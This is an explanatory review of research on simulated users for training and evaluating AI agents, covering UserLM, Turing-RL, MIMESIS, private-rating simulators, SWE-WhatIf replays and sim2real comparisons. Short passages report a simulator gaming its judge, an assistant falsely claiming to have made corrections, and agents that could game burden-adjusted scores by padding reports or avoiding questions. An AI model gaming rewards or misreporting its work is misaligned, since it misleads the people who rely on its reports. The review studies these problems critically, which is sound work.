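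loss = −E[Σₜ log P(uₜ₊₁ | cₜ)]

Here cₜ is a recorded conversation up to the assistant's latest reply, and uₜ₊₁ is the user's next message. UserLM also receives a short statement of the user's goal, which lets a developer steer the simulated conversation towards a chosen task.

Suppose a coding agent builds a page that exports rental records, and the developer replies "wrong time zone". The training loss falls when the simulator gives those three words a higher probability. Giving a higher probability to "the dates should use the customer's time zone" doesn't lower the loss, although the complaint is the same. This matters less with millions of conversations, because different people phrase the same complaint in different ways.

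A bigger gap is that conversation logs rarely record why people wrote what they did. Phan and colleagues found that training on the messages alone taught Qwen3.5-9B to answer directly, since the logs contained no thoughts to imitate. Before training, the model reasoned for a median of 540 words on a role-play test called Mistakes and scored 60.7. After supervised fine-tuning, it reasoned for 56 words and scored 25.7. Reinforcement learning then raised the score only to 36.0, and the median length of reasoning fell to one word.

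### Passing for the real user

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use a different target, which they call Turing-RL. A judge model reads some of a person's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible replies, one from the person and one from the simulator. It gives a score s from 1 (the person's reply is the real one) to 7 (the simulator's reply is the real one). The simulator's reward is

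r = (min(s, 5) − 1)/6

If the judge can't tell the replies apart, s is 4 and the reward is 0.5. The reward stops rising at s = 5, so it never exceeds 0.67. Wang, Zhang and colleagues added this cap because, in preliminary runs, the simulator exploited the judge by writing replies that seemed more human than the real ones.

This reward gives credit for the longer complaint about the time zone, but it could also give credit for "thanks, now add a download button", which many developers might write at that point. The judge is supposed to consider the user's motive but has to infer it from the conversation. A reply can therefore sound like the right person and still give the wrong verdict on the work, and the verdict is usually more important for training an agent.

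Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chats with language models and on Reddit discussions. They compared Turing-RL with training that rewarded either similarity to the real reply's content or the real reply's log-probability. A judge model not used in training rated the Turing-RL replies the most human-like in both settings. They also asked 360 people to pick the real reply from a pair.

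| Training | Chat: people picked the simulator | Reddit: people picked the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

A perfect imitation would score 50%, so 57% isn't clearly better than 50%. The 95% interval runs from 52% to 62%, which suggests the simulator matched people's idea of a human user slightly better than the real users did. The cap was meant to discourage large differences of this kind and may have kept this one small.

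None of these tasks involved programming. Wang, Zhang and colleagues showed that a simulator can learn to pass for a person in conversation, but they did not train an assistant with it, so their results don't establish whether an agent would learn more from it.

### How MIMESIS builds its simulator

MIMESIS connects the two steps. Phan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, first train a simulator, then freeze it and use it to train an agent. Each stage has its own reinforcement-learning objective. For the simulator it is

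J_sim(φ) = E[R_sim(c, ρ)]

where φ stands for the simulator's parameters, c is a simulation task, and ρ is what the simulator writes, which may be one reply or its side of a whole conversation. R_sim scores how well it played the user. For the agent, the objective is

J_agent(θ; φ̂) = E[R_agent(c, τ)]

where θ stands for the agent's parameters, φ̂ for the frozen simulator's, and τ for the whole conversation, including any tool calls. Here c is a task for the agent, and R_agent scores how well the agent does it. Training changes θ and leaves φ̂ alone. The simulator therefore affects the agent mainly through the conversations it produces, and only in some tasks, such as persuasion, does its reaction also decide whether the agent succeeded.

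Before the reinforcement learning, the simulator goes through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. The first uses 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations and has the same target as UserLM. The second uses only 2,155 conversations from the ThoughtTrace dataset, in which users reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. The simulator learns from these reports to write a thought before each message, and the agent sees only the message. With this step, the finished simulator reasoned for a median of 583 words on the Mistakes test and scored 63.0, slightly above the score of the model it started from.

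The reinforcement learning then covers 24 kinds of task. Twenty-three come from SOUL, a benchmark of human simulation, and the last teaches the simulator to be a difficult user. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to sort difficult users' behaviour in the ThoughtTrace conversations into 13 categories. The most common were judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated (285 cases), tightening the requirements after the assistant had made progress (94), and refusing to answer a clarifying question or answering only part of it (78). All three also occur in requests for code.

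The simulator practises these behaviours as a customer talking to a support agent, and in a third of the conversations it has no special behaviour to show. Its reward for the difficult ones is

r = (2 × behaviour + 1.5 × timing + 1 × naturalness + 0.5 × consistency)/5

Each part scores between 0 and 1, and the reward is halved if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of acting it out. Consistency, which means keeping to the facts of the scenario, has little weight, so a simulated customer who withholds information convincingly but contradicts the facts of the case could still score 0.9. In practice, consistency hardly changed during training.

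The simulator can overdo a trait, however. In one τ-bench scenario, the user wants a cheaper desk lamp and is reluctant to share personal details. The person who played this user asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then gave both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave the details straight away. The 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS kept refusing and finally asked for a transfer, while the 4-billion-parameter version hesitated and then cooperated, much like the person.

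On average, the larger version of MIMESIS did better than prompted models. It scored 65.7 on SOUL, where the best prompted model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9. On RealUserSim, which compares simulated conversations with recorded ones, the scores were 94.0 and 80.6. The small lead on SOUL may come from training on 23 SOUL tasks, as the benchmark has 23 datasets. GPT-5.5 was also a judge in training and in the SOUL evaluation. The RealUserSim result is stronger evidence, although on another benchmark a judge could tell MIMESIS from people about 89% of the time.

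### Training an agent against the frozen simulator

Phan and colleagues trained the agent in environments from *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The eight environments, none of which involves programming, include planning a trip around the user's preferences, finding out what the user wants from a vague request, handling customer service tasks from τ-bench, and guessing a rule that maps numbers to numbers.

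Phan and colleagues trained the agent, Qwen3-8B, in five of the eight environments, then tested it in all eight with nine other models playing the user. InfoPO, a method from Kong and colleagues, rewards turns in which the user's answer changes what the agent does next.

| Training method | Simulated user in training | Mean score with the nine test users |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18.5 |
| GRPO | GPT-5.5 | 26.1 |
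| InfoPO | MIMESIS-9B | 26.6 |
| GRPO | MIMESIS-9B | 29.5 |
| GRPO with coaching | MIMESIS-9B | 31.1 |

With GRPO, the agent trained with MIMESIS beat the one trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine test users. This is less conclusive than nine separate experiments, because every comparison uses the same two trained agents, and a lucky training run would affect all nine. InfoPO with the same MIMESIS users did about as well as GRPO with GPT-5.5, so a better simulator doesn't guarantee a better agent.

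The gain from MIMESIS is also uneven. The overall score is consistent with an average weighted by the number of test tasks, which would mean that two environments account for nearly two thirds of the 3.4-point gain. In the number game, the agent's score rose from 6.3 to 20.5, but the user there mainly supplies the result for a number, so it's hard to see why a more human-like user would help. In the environment for vague requests, the score rose from 165 to 193 on a scale that goes above 100. This is more encouraging for coding assistants, because the agent had to find out what someone wanted in an environment it hadn't trained in. On trip planning, which makes up almost half of the test tasks, the gain was only half a point.

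The scoring also penalizes questions, because each reward loses 20% of its value for every turn the agent takes to reach it. A reward that comes after three questions counts for 0.8³ = 0.51 of its full value. Some environments also reward useful questions directly. A coding agent trained with the discount alone might guess at a requirement that it should have asked about.

### Coaching from simulated thoughts

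The method in the last row of the table also uses the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, a coaching model reads one of the agent's replies and the simulated user's thought and message in response, then writes a short note on what the agent could have done better. As with Cursor's hints, the agent with the note acts as the teacher and the agent without it as the student.

The method doesn't produce a new reply. It gives each token of the old reply a weight,

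g = σ(β(log p_teacher − log p_student))

where σ is the same function as in SWEET-RL's loss and β is 5. If the note makes a token twice as probable, its weight is 32/33, or 0.97. If the note makes it half as probable, its weight is 0.03. Training then raises the probability of the tokens with high weights more than that of the others. This is added to the usual GRPO loss at a hundredth of full strength, so the task reward still counts.

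Coaching raised the mean score from 29.5 to 31.1. Trip planning more than accounts for the increase, rising from 13.8 to 17.4, while customer service and the number game got slightly worse. A trip planner has to learn many preferences that the user hasn't mentioned, and a private thought may well reveal which one the agent missed. But Phan and colleagues point out that a model generates these thoughts, so they aren't observations of what a person was thinking. If the simulator invents a preference that real users don't have, the note will pass it on.

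### Difficult users, other simulators and real people

It's unclear how much the simulator's difficult behaviours helped the agent. Phan and colleagues found that including these behaviours in the simulator's training improved its match with people on three benchmarks, but their agent experiments used only the full version. Training another agent with a version of MIMESIS that differed only in being more forthcoming would show whether practice with users who hold back information makes a difference. Phan and colleagues cite *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) as evidence that training with more varied, human-like users makes agents more robust.

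Every test user in the MIMESIS experiments was also a model, but Qian and colleagues included real people in their tests. They trained agents with Qwen3-32B, a fairly weak open model, as the user, and what the agents learned carried over when GPT-4o replaced it. Training with GPT-4o from the start was faster and gave better results. The agents could do better with real people than with simulated users, which Qian and colleagues attribute to the guidance that people naturally offer.

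That seems to conflict with the τ-bench comparison, where real users were much harder to serve than prompted models. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone playing a guessing game with an agent might volunteer a hint, while τ-bench gives people a role to play, such as a customer who doesn't want to share personal details. Users of coding agents could resemble either group. Kim and colleagues found that developers' first messages contain little beyond the problem, but a developer who needs working code has a reason to answer questions. Neither study tested this.

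### Private ratings as a source of reward

A realistic simulated user isn't always a good judge. In one recorded chat, an assistant told an English learner that it had added some missing commas, but its corrected sentences didn't contain them. The learner thanked it. MIMESIS also accepted the explanation, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all pointed out inconsistencies. MIMESIS's response was closer to the learner's, but training on its satisfaction would have rewarded the assistant for a mistake.

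In most of the experiments so far, the reward came from the task or from a separate judge. Naous and colleagues train a simulator that can provide it directly. Before each message, the simulator writes what they call a latent evaluation state, which the assistant doesn't see. It contains a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instructions, whether the user is about to criticise or praise the reply, and a few words of feedback. In symbols, the simulator models

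P(z, u | c) = P(z | c) · P(u | z, c)

where c is the conversation so far, z is the private state and u is the public message. Because the simulator writes z first, its message can depend on its opinion of the assistant's work.

One of their examples is a conversation about building a browser extension. The simulated user privately rates a reply 1 out of 5 and notes "Invalid JSON format", but its message is only the error text. An ordinary simulator would produce the same kind of message, and a developer would need another model to infer the user's satisfaction. The private state already includes the rating. Earlier in the conversation the rating was 2, and after the assistant gave useful instructions it was 5. The reward is the average rating, which would be 2.67 for these three turns.

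The ratings used for training came from Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than from users. Naous and colleagues gave it about 136,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT, and had it infer the user's state from the conversation and the user's next message. In about 85% of cases, that message neither criticised nor praised the assistant, so Gemini often had little evidence of what the user thought. The researchers also told it to consider only what an ordinary person could check at a glance. This makes the simulated users more realistic but also gives them the same weakness as Wen and colleagues' reviewers, so code that looks right but contains a hidden bug could get a 4 or a 5.

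### How well the ratings match people's

Naous and colleagues compared the simulator's ratings with real ones from 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on mathematics or on writing a document, then rated it. They averaged the simulator's ratings over all turns of each conversation. The table shows, for versions of Gemma 3, the rank correlation between this average and the person's rating.

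| Size of simulator | Prompted | Trained with private states |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training clearly helped the two smaller models, but the difference for the largest could be due to chance. A correlation of 0.38 is moderate. If the ratings were jointly normal, the simulator would agree with people about which of two conversations was better roughly 63% of the time. Agreement on single turns, which the assistant's training depends on, could be worse, because averaging over a conversation removes some of the noise. None of these conversations was about code.

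### An assistant trained on the ratings

Naous and colleagues trained a small assistant model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in three-turn conversations with a 4-billion-parameter user simulator. The reward came from the simulator's own rating in some runs and from a separate 14-billion-parameter judge in others. They tested the trained assistants on 1,024 WildBench tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each answer against a list of requirements.

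| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (assistant before training) | None | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Simulator's rating | 40.5% |
| Trained on messages only | Judge | 40.6% |
| Trained with private states | Judge | 41.1% |
| Trained with private states | Simulator's rating | 41.4% |

Reinforcement learning with any of these simulators produced most of the improvement. Training with a prompted user and a judge produced 11.0 of the 12.7 points, and the remaining 1.6 or so could partly reflect chance differences between training runs. The reported variation of up to about one point doesn't include those differences, because it comes from sampling each finished assistant three times.

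Training with the simulator's own ratings took less than half the computation of training with the 14-billion-parameter judge, because no separate judge had to read every turn. Switching to a 3-billion-parameter judge was a poor way to reduce computation, since the assistant then met only 34.8% of the requirements.

The prompted simulator's ratings were almost as useful as the trained simulator's, even though they matched people's ratings much less well (0.24 against 0.38). This may be because both sets of ratings were good enough to teach a small model the basics of following instructions, or because the checklists don't measure the things on which people and the prompted simulator disagree.

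The WildChat conversations include requests for code, and some users complain about code that failed to run. But Naous and colleagues don't report separate results for code, and no people used the trained assistants. They give checklist scores only for the finished assistants, so their results can't show whether the simulator's ratings would keep rising after the quality of the work had started to fall, as the proxy scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

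## Replaying recorded coding sessions with a simulated user

Naous and colleagues trained their simulator on conversations about all kinds of subjects. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) simulate only users of coding agents and base each simulated user on one recorded session. They use a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Luna, without further training, and prompt it with a description of what the recorded user wanted. A developer can then give the same work to a new agent and see how that user might have steered it.

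Resending the recorded user messages doesn't work once the new agent does something different from the original. In one session, a user asks for a small patch to a command-line tool, and the agent starts editing. The user rejects the edit and asks for a new branch (a separate line of changes) first. If another agent begins by creating a branch, that message no longer makes sense. Huang, Du and Lan give the same reason for using a simulated developer in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026).

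Kim, Wu and Kim's aim is *faithful adaptability*. The simulated user should react to things the recorded agent never did, but only in ways that the recording supports. They compare their design with two earlier ones:

- Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, give the simulator a script for each recorded session. It lists the user's later messages and the situation that calls for each one. The simulator decides when to send a message or stay silent, but the content and order stay close to the recording.
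- Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, prompt a model to act as a terse senior developer who reveals the requirements of a benchmark task one at a time. This user can respond to anything, but doesn't represent a particular person.

### The intent model

SWE-WhatIf turns each recording into an *intent model*, which lists the outcomes the user wanted, the criteria for satisfying each one, and the conditions under which the user raised it. The table shows the intent model for the session above, in which the user wanted `entire explain` to print its help text when given an argument without the necessary flag.

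| Intent | Criteria | Raised when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Print the help text | It appears for an argument without a flag, and all other uses work as before | Opening request |
| 2. Put the patch on a new branch | The branch holds the changes, and none are committed elsewhere | Any time |
| 3. Review the changes | The agent approves them or requests changes | Intent 1 is satisfied |
| 4. Add a hint explaining why the help text appears | The hint appears, and adding it is a small change | A review suggests it |

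Three Claude Opus 5.5 agents build the model for about 3 dollars per session. One drafts it, another checks the draft against the recording, and the third corrects it. A criterion may require a particular approach only if the user requested or explicitly accepted it, so that a new agent can solve the problem in its own way.

### One turn of a replay

After each turn by the new agent, the simulator takes three steps.

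1. **Assess.** A language model reads the agent's work and judges which criteria and conditions it meets.
2. **Update.** Ordinary code changes the state of each intent. For example, a blocked intent opens when its conditions are met, and the simulated user abandons an intent after four agent turns without progress on it.
3. **Respond.** A language model chooses which intents to express and writes the message in the user's style, using a profile of the user's typical length, punctuation and politeness.

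In one replay, the new agent's patch printed the help text for an argument without a flag, but also for an argument with one. The simulator marked the first criterion of intent 1 as met and the second as unmet, and the simulated user asked the agent to fix the second. The agent fixed it, which made intent 3 available, and the simulated user requested a review. The review approved the patch without suggesting a hint, so the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay, the review suggested the hint and the simulated user asked for it.

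The same example also shows that the intent model can lose the order in which the user wants things done. It specifies that the patch should end up on a branch, but not that the agent should create the branch before editing. The published summary of the new agent's first turn mentions edits and tests but no new branch. The real user objected at this point, but the simulated user didn't mention a branch in any of its first three replies.

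### Scoring success and burden

A language model writes a list of goals from the recording, and another checks which of them the new agent met. Kim, Wu and Kim then adjust the result for how much steering the agent needed:

burden-adjusted success = s × (n_real + 1)/(n_sim + 1)

Here s is the share of goals met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. Suppose the agent meets 80% of the goals and the real user sent four messages. If the simulated user sends nine, the score is 0.8 × 5/10 = 0.40. With four simulated messages it would be 0.80, and with one it would be 0.8 × 5/2 = 2.0, so the score can exceed 1.

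Kim, Wu and Kim used this score to rank five models on 58 tasks. Their ranking agreed with Agent Arena, which ranks models by real users' sessions, on nine of the ten pairs of models, while SWE-Together's ranking agreed on eight. A one-pair difference is too small to establish that SWE-WhatIf better reflects real users. Without the adjustment, the share of goals met would have matched Agent Arena's order, but the adjustment swapped the two lowest models.

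### Tests on 89 sessions

The tests used 65 sessions from SWE-Together and 24 from SWE-chat, the collection by Baumann and colleagues. In every session, the user had objected to something the agent did. All the simulators ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The SWE-Interact version received the outcomes and criteria from SWE-WhatIf's intent models. Unlike the original, it couldn't inspect the code, so its results don't measure the original design. A fourth, goal-prompted simulator received the same outcomes and criteria without a persona.

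In the first test, each simulator wrote the user's next message at every point in the recordings, and GPT-6.1 Sol rated how similar it was to the real message in content and style. In a harder version, the simulator wrote three consecutive replies. The last column of the table comes from a separate test of adaptation.

| Simulator | Similarity, single replies (0–100) | Similarity, three replies (0–100) | Wins for the agent that avoided the user's objections |
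|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 26.3 | 24.8 | 55.1% |
| SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 31.4 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3% |

A score of 53.2 corresponds to about 3.1 on the judge's scale of 1 to 5. That is modest, given that the intent model comes from the whole recording, including the replies the simulator must reproduce. SWE-Together's script even contains the later messages word for word. The test therefore measures how well a simulator reproduces a known user's messages at the right moment, not whether it can predict what a new user would say.

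SWE-WhatIf's lead on single replies also comes mostly from style. On content alone, it scored 49.5 and SWE-Together scored 49.0. The content gap was larger over three replies (42.7 against 39.1). When Kim, Wu and Kim paraphrased the sessions and merged some messages, the two simulators had almost the same overall similarity, at 45.1 and 44.7.

The adaptation test is more informative, because a recording can't show what its user would have said to a different agent. Kim, Wu and Kim replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the actions the user had objected to and another told to avoid them. If the simulated user reacts to what the agent does, the second agent should usually have the higher burden-adjusted success. With SWE-WhatIf, the second agent won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. It scored higher on 52 tasks and lower on 23, which would be very unlikely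 by chance (p = 0.001). With the other three designs, the result was indistinguishable from chance.

These tests compare each simulator only with chance, so they don't establish that SWE-WhatIf adapts better than SWE-Together. Even a perfect simulator might not reach 100%, because the agent may be instructed to avoid an objection by asking the user before committing changes, and the user's answer counts as another message.

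### Sixteen people and their simulated selves

Language models wrote the intent models, played the users, and judged similarity and success. The main human check was a study with 16 users of coding agents, including four software engineers and six people in non-technical roles. Each provided a recorded session, and SWE-WhatIf replayed part of it with three agents for up to three turns each.

Thirteen participants agreed that the simulated user made requests and reacted as they would, and 13 agreed that it worded its messages as they would. When participants rated individual replies, they recognised themselves in 49%, only partly in 38%, and not at all in 13%. These judgements are better evidence than the similarity scores because participants knew what they had wanted and were judging reactions to agents that weren't in the recording.

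Three participants said the simulated user kept insisting on something they would have let go. In one case, the simulator kept asking for a live test after the agent explained that it had no network access. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a simulator treats a user's annoyance with the original agent as a permanent trait and stays dissatisfied even when a new agent does the work well.

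Before reading the replays, the participants predicted how the three agents would rank. Afterwards, 14 of the 16 ranked them differently, and ten had a different favourite. These numbers are close to chance. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated rankings would differ for about 13 of 16 people, and the favourite would differ for about 11. The predictions had little or no relation to the later rankings, which Kim, Wu and Kim take as a sign that replays can help people choose an agent. The replays may have taught the participants something, or three turns in a partly reconstructed project may be too little to judge an agent by. The study didn't check whether anyone got better results from the agent they came to prefer.

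### What the simulators' errors would teach an agent

Kim, Wu and Kim also checked the replays from the adaptation test for four kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the replays, and its labels agreed fairly well with one researcher's on a sample (Cohen's κ = 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows the share of replays with at least one error of each kind.

| Simulator | Asks too early | Asks for extra work | Stays passive where the user stepped in | Leaves out a request |
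|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

Kim, Wu and Kim use the simulator only to evaluate agents, not to train them. What follows is therefore inference about what an agent would learn if its reward were burden-adjusted success.

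Extra requests from simulated users would probably teach the agent to do work nobody wants. SWE-WhatIf's simulated users sometimes ask for a list of the changes or for the checks to be run again, although the real user never did. If the real user sent four messages and the agent meets 80% of the goals, one extra request lowers its score from 0.80 to 0.67. The agent could avoid this by pasting every change into its report and repeating its checks before anyone asks. Real users would then have to read the longer reports and wait for the repeated checks.

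Premature requests make the agent's job easier. An agent that always hears the requirements early has less reason to ask about them or to write code that is easy to change. The formula makes this worse because a user who puts four requests into one message sends fewer messages, which raises the score. *ARGUS* (2026), which studies simulated users in customer service and similar tasks, warns that agents trained on task success alone could learn to exploit such shortcuts. The problem may be hard to detect from the reward. In *UserProxyBench*, premature disclosure was the most common failure of simulated users, but the agent's pass rate was only 4.3 percentage points lower on average when it occurred.

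When the new agent departed from the recording, SWE-Together's script often had no suitable message, so the simulated user accepted the work or told the agent to continue. Training on these passive replies would teach the agent that objectionable actions are acceptable. For example, if the agent commits changes too early and the user says "continue", nothing in the conversation discourages it from doing so again, and the final code may not show the problem either.

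The scripted user can be passive and still sound human. Wu and colleagues asked four annotators to compare real and simulated users, and the annotators picked the simulated one as real in 46% of their judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Natural wording is expected because the script is based on the real user's messages, but it doesn't show whether the user should have objected at a given point.

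Even with an error-free simulated user, the score would penalize questions, as the per-turn discount did in the MIMESIS experiments. If an agent would otherwise finish with four messages, the same number as in the recording, one question that needs an answer multiplies its score by 5/6. The question raises the score only if it increases the share of goals met by more than a fifth, for example from 60% to over 72%.

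### What the recording leaves out

The simulated user gives no feedback on anything the recorded user never reacted to. If a new agent fills the code with comments and the recording contains no reaction to comments, the simulated user ignores them, and the agent could pick up such habits in training. Kim, Wu and Kim also assume that users accepted whatever they didn't object to. As with code survival, this counts a flaw the user overlooked as work the user wanted.

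The simulated user acts only by sending messages, whereas real users often change the code themselves. According to *SWE-Touch*, 59% of SWE-chat sessions contain user-written changes to the project. When a developer fixes the agent's mistake without commenting on it, the intent model has no complaint to include, and the burden-adjusted score doesn't count the developer's work.

*VibeSWEBench* converts recorded failures into separate tasks that keep the user's own corrections, so it doesn't need a simulated user. But each task has only one turn, so it can't show how the user would respond to what the new agent does next.

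## How simulated users' behaviour and ratings differ from people's

A replay can compare a simulated developer only with what one real developer wrote. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a more direct comparison by having 451 people take the simulated user's place in 165 tasks. The tasks come from τ-bench and involve customer service, not coding. For example, a customer asks an airline's agent to change a booking or a shop's agent to process a return.

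Some of the results probably apply to code, because the same kinds of general-purpose model simulate users in coding experiments. Others may not, because a τ-bench customer follows written instructions in a task with one correct outcome, while a developer can run and edit the code and may work out what they want along the way. Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding.

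### Measuring behaviour, outcomes and ratings

Participants in the United States played customers talking to an agent that ran on GPT-5.2, then filled in a survey. Three groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Thirty-one language models also played customers with the same agent.

The researchers compared the customers' messages on four behavioural measures, mostly by searching for particular words and patterns.

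| Measure | Example | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Order numbers and other identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

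Each measure averages several such comparisons, scored with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H)

M is the model's average and H is the human average. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × 30.6/64.3 = 48. Because the formula uses averages, a model can score well without resembling any one person. If half of all customers were always polite and the other half never were, a model that was polite in half of its messages would score 100.

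*Outcome calibration* compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated users and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the two success rates at each level, weighted by the number of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. If the agent completes 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones with people, but 90% and 30% with simulated users, the overall success rate is 60% both times, yet the ECE is 0.10.

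For the ratings comparison, models answered the survey about the same conversations that the participants had rated. The score is 100 minus the average error, with the error measured as a percentage of the rating scale.

### The User-Sim Index

The User-Sim Index (USI) is the average of these six scores:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval)/6

D1 to D4 are the behavioural measures in the order of the table, and Eval is the score for ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models:

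(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3)/6 = 76.0

The corresponding score for people, from comparing the participant groups, was 92.7. Communication style accounts for 42% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, and ratings for another 23%. DeepSeek-V3.1's reactions to errors were much closer to people's (87.6 against 93.5).

The index is therefore a rough guide to choosing a simulator for training. It gives communication style the same weight as outcome calibration, although communication style includes how often a customer uses dashes, which is unlikely to matter to an agent. The gap in ratings between people and models may also be overstated. People scored 97.4, an average error of 2.6% of the scale, which is surprisingly small for strangers who each had a separate conversation. If that figure compares group averages while the models' errors come from single conversations, part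 of the gap is due to the difference in method.

### Easier customers

In one task, the agent asked a customer for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The human participant wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, whereas the participant took eight. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found this pattern across the simulated users, which gave more information early on than people did, cooperated more and used less accusatory language when something went wrong. However, their count of reactions to errors covers all messages, including those that didn't follow an error.

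The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models acting as users, reaching 77.8%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulated users put the agent in an "easy mode". That is plausible, but realistic conversation and outcomes don't always go together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same ECE as people (0.081) but an index of only 60.3, while GPT-5.1 had a higher index (73.5) but a worse ECE (0.172).

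Telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers instructed it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Its politeness and early disclosure moved closer to people's, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

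### Ratings that are too high

The researchers looked more closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people's ratings was about average for the models. Its overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 points from 1 to 5. It overrated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale. GPT-5.1 was rating conversations that people had held, so the difference can't be explained by its own conversations being easier. It was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the task had succeeded.

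How much inflated ratings matter depends on how a developer uses them. If every rating is 0.7 points too high, reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at a task isn't affected, because the differences between their ratings stay the same. But a developer who fine-tunes only on sessions rated 4 or higher would include work that people would rate as low as 3.3. Inflated ratings can also hit the top of the scale, so attempts that people would rate 4 and 5 both get a 5.

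The average error doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 ranks good conversations above bad ones. Rankings can be accurate even when a simulated user behaves unrealistically. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a simulated user in conversational search wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Yet ranking search systems by the model's relevance judgements gave much the same order as the official assessments, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of up to 0.91.

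### The automatic reward and the quality people perceived

τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the database ends up in the expected state and 0 otherwise. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful. They considered 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. If both figures use the same definition of success, people were no more likely to report success when the reward was 1. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were also almost the same for both rewards.

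The participants weren't necessarily right each time. They couldn't inspect the database, so if the agent returned the wrong item and said everything was done, a customer might be satisfied even though the reward of 0 was correct. In other cases the agent rightly refused a request that the shop's policy didn't allow. The reward was 1 in 81% of these cases, but the customer still didn't get what they wanted. The reward can also be wrong, since later audits found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench.

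Neither a rule of this kind nor human ratings can therefore replace the other. The same is probably true for code. A unit test can catch a bug that the user overlooks, but it doesn't detect unnecessary questions, as in ColBench's backend task.

All the conversations used the same agent, which limits the result. A rule that is poor at predicting which of one agent's conversations people prefer might still identify the better of two very different agents.

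### Differences between groups of users

The participants in that study all lived in the United States, and 89% of them spoke mainly English. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using τ-bench's retail tasks and an agent that ran on GPT-4o.

Changing only the model that simulated the customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, raised the agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who changed the simulator and the agent together could mistake that nine-point gain for an improvement in the agent. The researchers note that Sonnet 4.5's training data may have included the benchmark.

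The human study used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. This selection fixed the simulated success rate at 50%. The table shows the results with participants aged 18 to 34 and gives the calibration error in percentage points.

| Group | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
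| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The evidence is strongest for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Overall, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with AAVE speakers and 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English. Calibration error was 20.3 for the AAVE speakers and 11.7 for the Standard American English speakers. The difference in success remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (33.4% against 52.1%), although that AAVE group had only 22 people. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were White, so the effect of dialect can't be separated from that of other differences between the groups.

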